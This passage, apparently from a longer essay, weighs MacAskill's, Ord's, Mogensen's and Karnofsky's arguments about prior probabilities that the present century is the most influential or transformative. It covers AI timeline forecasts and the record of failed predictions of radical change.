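Other commenters pointed out that both methods would have done badly in the past. MacAskill's would have implied that people were very unlikely to reach the Moon in humanity's first million years, and Ord's that they were unlikely to take as long as they did. Ord's approach suits transformative change better, because such change could happen this century whether or not another century matters more. However, his 5% depends on counting lives, and the same rule gives 0.05% if we count years.

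Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects instead that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity has a vast future, whereas Parfit thought the present was so important because humanity might not survive it. When the number of people *N* is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be 10 people or 1,000. The average number is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2%. But the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 5%, because the small population contributes much more to it.

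Mogensen applies this to the number of people alive now or still to come. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, your chance of being among the million most influential of them is at least 1 in 77,000. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure for a trillion trillion people. This shows how easily tiny priors can change, but the 10% is a judgement about present dangers and needs its own evidence.

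### Fast change without unusual influence

The century that changes fastest is not necessarily the most influential. MacAskill suggests that even if the twentieth century mattered more than the seventeenth, an individual might have had more influence in the seventeenth, when there were about a fifth as many people. Rapid change can also reduce influence by making long-term plans harder to carry out.

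MacAskill nevertheless regards fast growth as the best argument that the present is unusually influential. Growth at today's rate can't last another 10,000 years, and faster progress makes it more likely that someone will soon invent a technology that decides the future. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us. But spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is only 0.1% for each, so growth alone gives little reason to choose this century over the next few.

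A century can be transformative without being the most influential or the fastest-changing one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both count as transformative, and a third such revolution could be followed by a fourth. MacAskill's one in a hundred million is therefore the wrong prior for a forecast of transformative change, although it is a fair caution against the further claim that the whole future depends on us.

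MacAskill put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and called even that range very unstable. By 2025 he had partly changed his mind, and 80,000 Hours called him "wrong(ish)" on the subject in a section heading of its interview with him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. This is the kind of specific evidence he had asked for, but people who doubt that AI will speed up research so much have no reason to change their minds as he did.

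### Who bears the burden of proof

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), says it is reasonable to demand very good arguments for such forecasts, then asks what starting probability could justify that demand. For the claim that this is the most important century, he first considers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, assuming our future is as long as our past. If humanity could last for billions of years, the starting probability falls below 1 in 10 million.

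Karnofsky raises the starting probability again by asking when a civilisation that spans the galaxy might begin. If there is a 10% chance that this happens in the next 10,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. His own estimate for this century is 15 to 30%, which he admits still requires a good deal of evidence.

He needs much less for the arrival of AI that can do what people can. He cites a report from his foundation, Open Philanthropy, that relies on little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI without success. Researchers founded the field only in 1956, so the effort in the coming decades will be large compared with all the effort so far. The report gives a probability of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These figures depend on judgement too, and the range for 2100 runs from 5% to 35%. Laplace's rule, applied to the 65 years up to 2021,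 would give 54% by 2100. That is too high, because the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year.

Going from 20% to Karnofsky's two in three by 2100 raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1. This requires evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 8, compared with ten million in MacAskill's argument. DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence therefore makes sense for some claims about this century but not all.

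Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people who live in the most important century to conclude that they don't. This objection is weaker, because a rule can give those few people the wrong answer and still be the best one for someone who knows nothing else about their time. Continuing to rely on it is a mistake once specific evidence is available.

### Predictions that failed

Confident predictions of radical change also have a poor record. Three from the 1960s are well known:

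- In 1960 von Foerster's team made its forecast, presumably in jest, of an infinite population by 2026.
- In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Computers in 1985 were nowhere near this.
- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer.

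Simon's forecast came at the height of early optimism about AI, which a review cited by Karnofsky dates to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow commercial programs. Karnofsky concludes that excessive forecasts came in one period rather than continuously. The review comes from Karnofsky's own foundation, but its author admits he is unsure whether he would have seen through the optimism at the time.

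These cases don't give us a base rate, because nobody knows how many similar predictions people made or how many came true. MacAskill lists the train, the bicycle and nuclear power among technologies whose dangers people overestimated, but he calls his examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people underreact. A proper count would have to include failed forecasts of little change, such as Ricardo's belief that growth would end in a stationary state.

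We can use the failed predictions to estimate how often people have convincing reasons to expect a great change that never comes. MacAskill guessed that this might happen in one century out of a hundred. If so, and if people in the most important century would certainly have such reasons, having them now raises the probability that this is that century from Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 to about 9%. If false alarms happen in one century out of ten, the probability rises to only 1%. All three failed predictions date from a single decade, so MacAskill's guess is probably too low for modern times.
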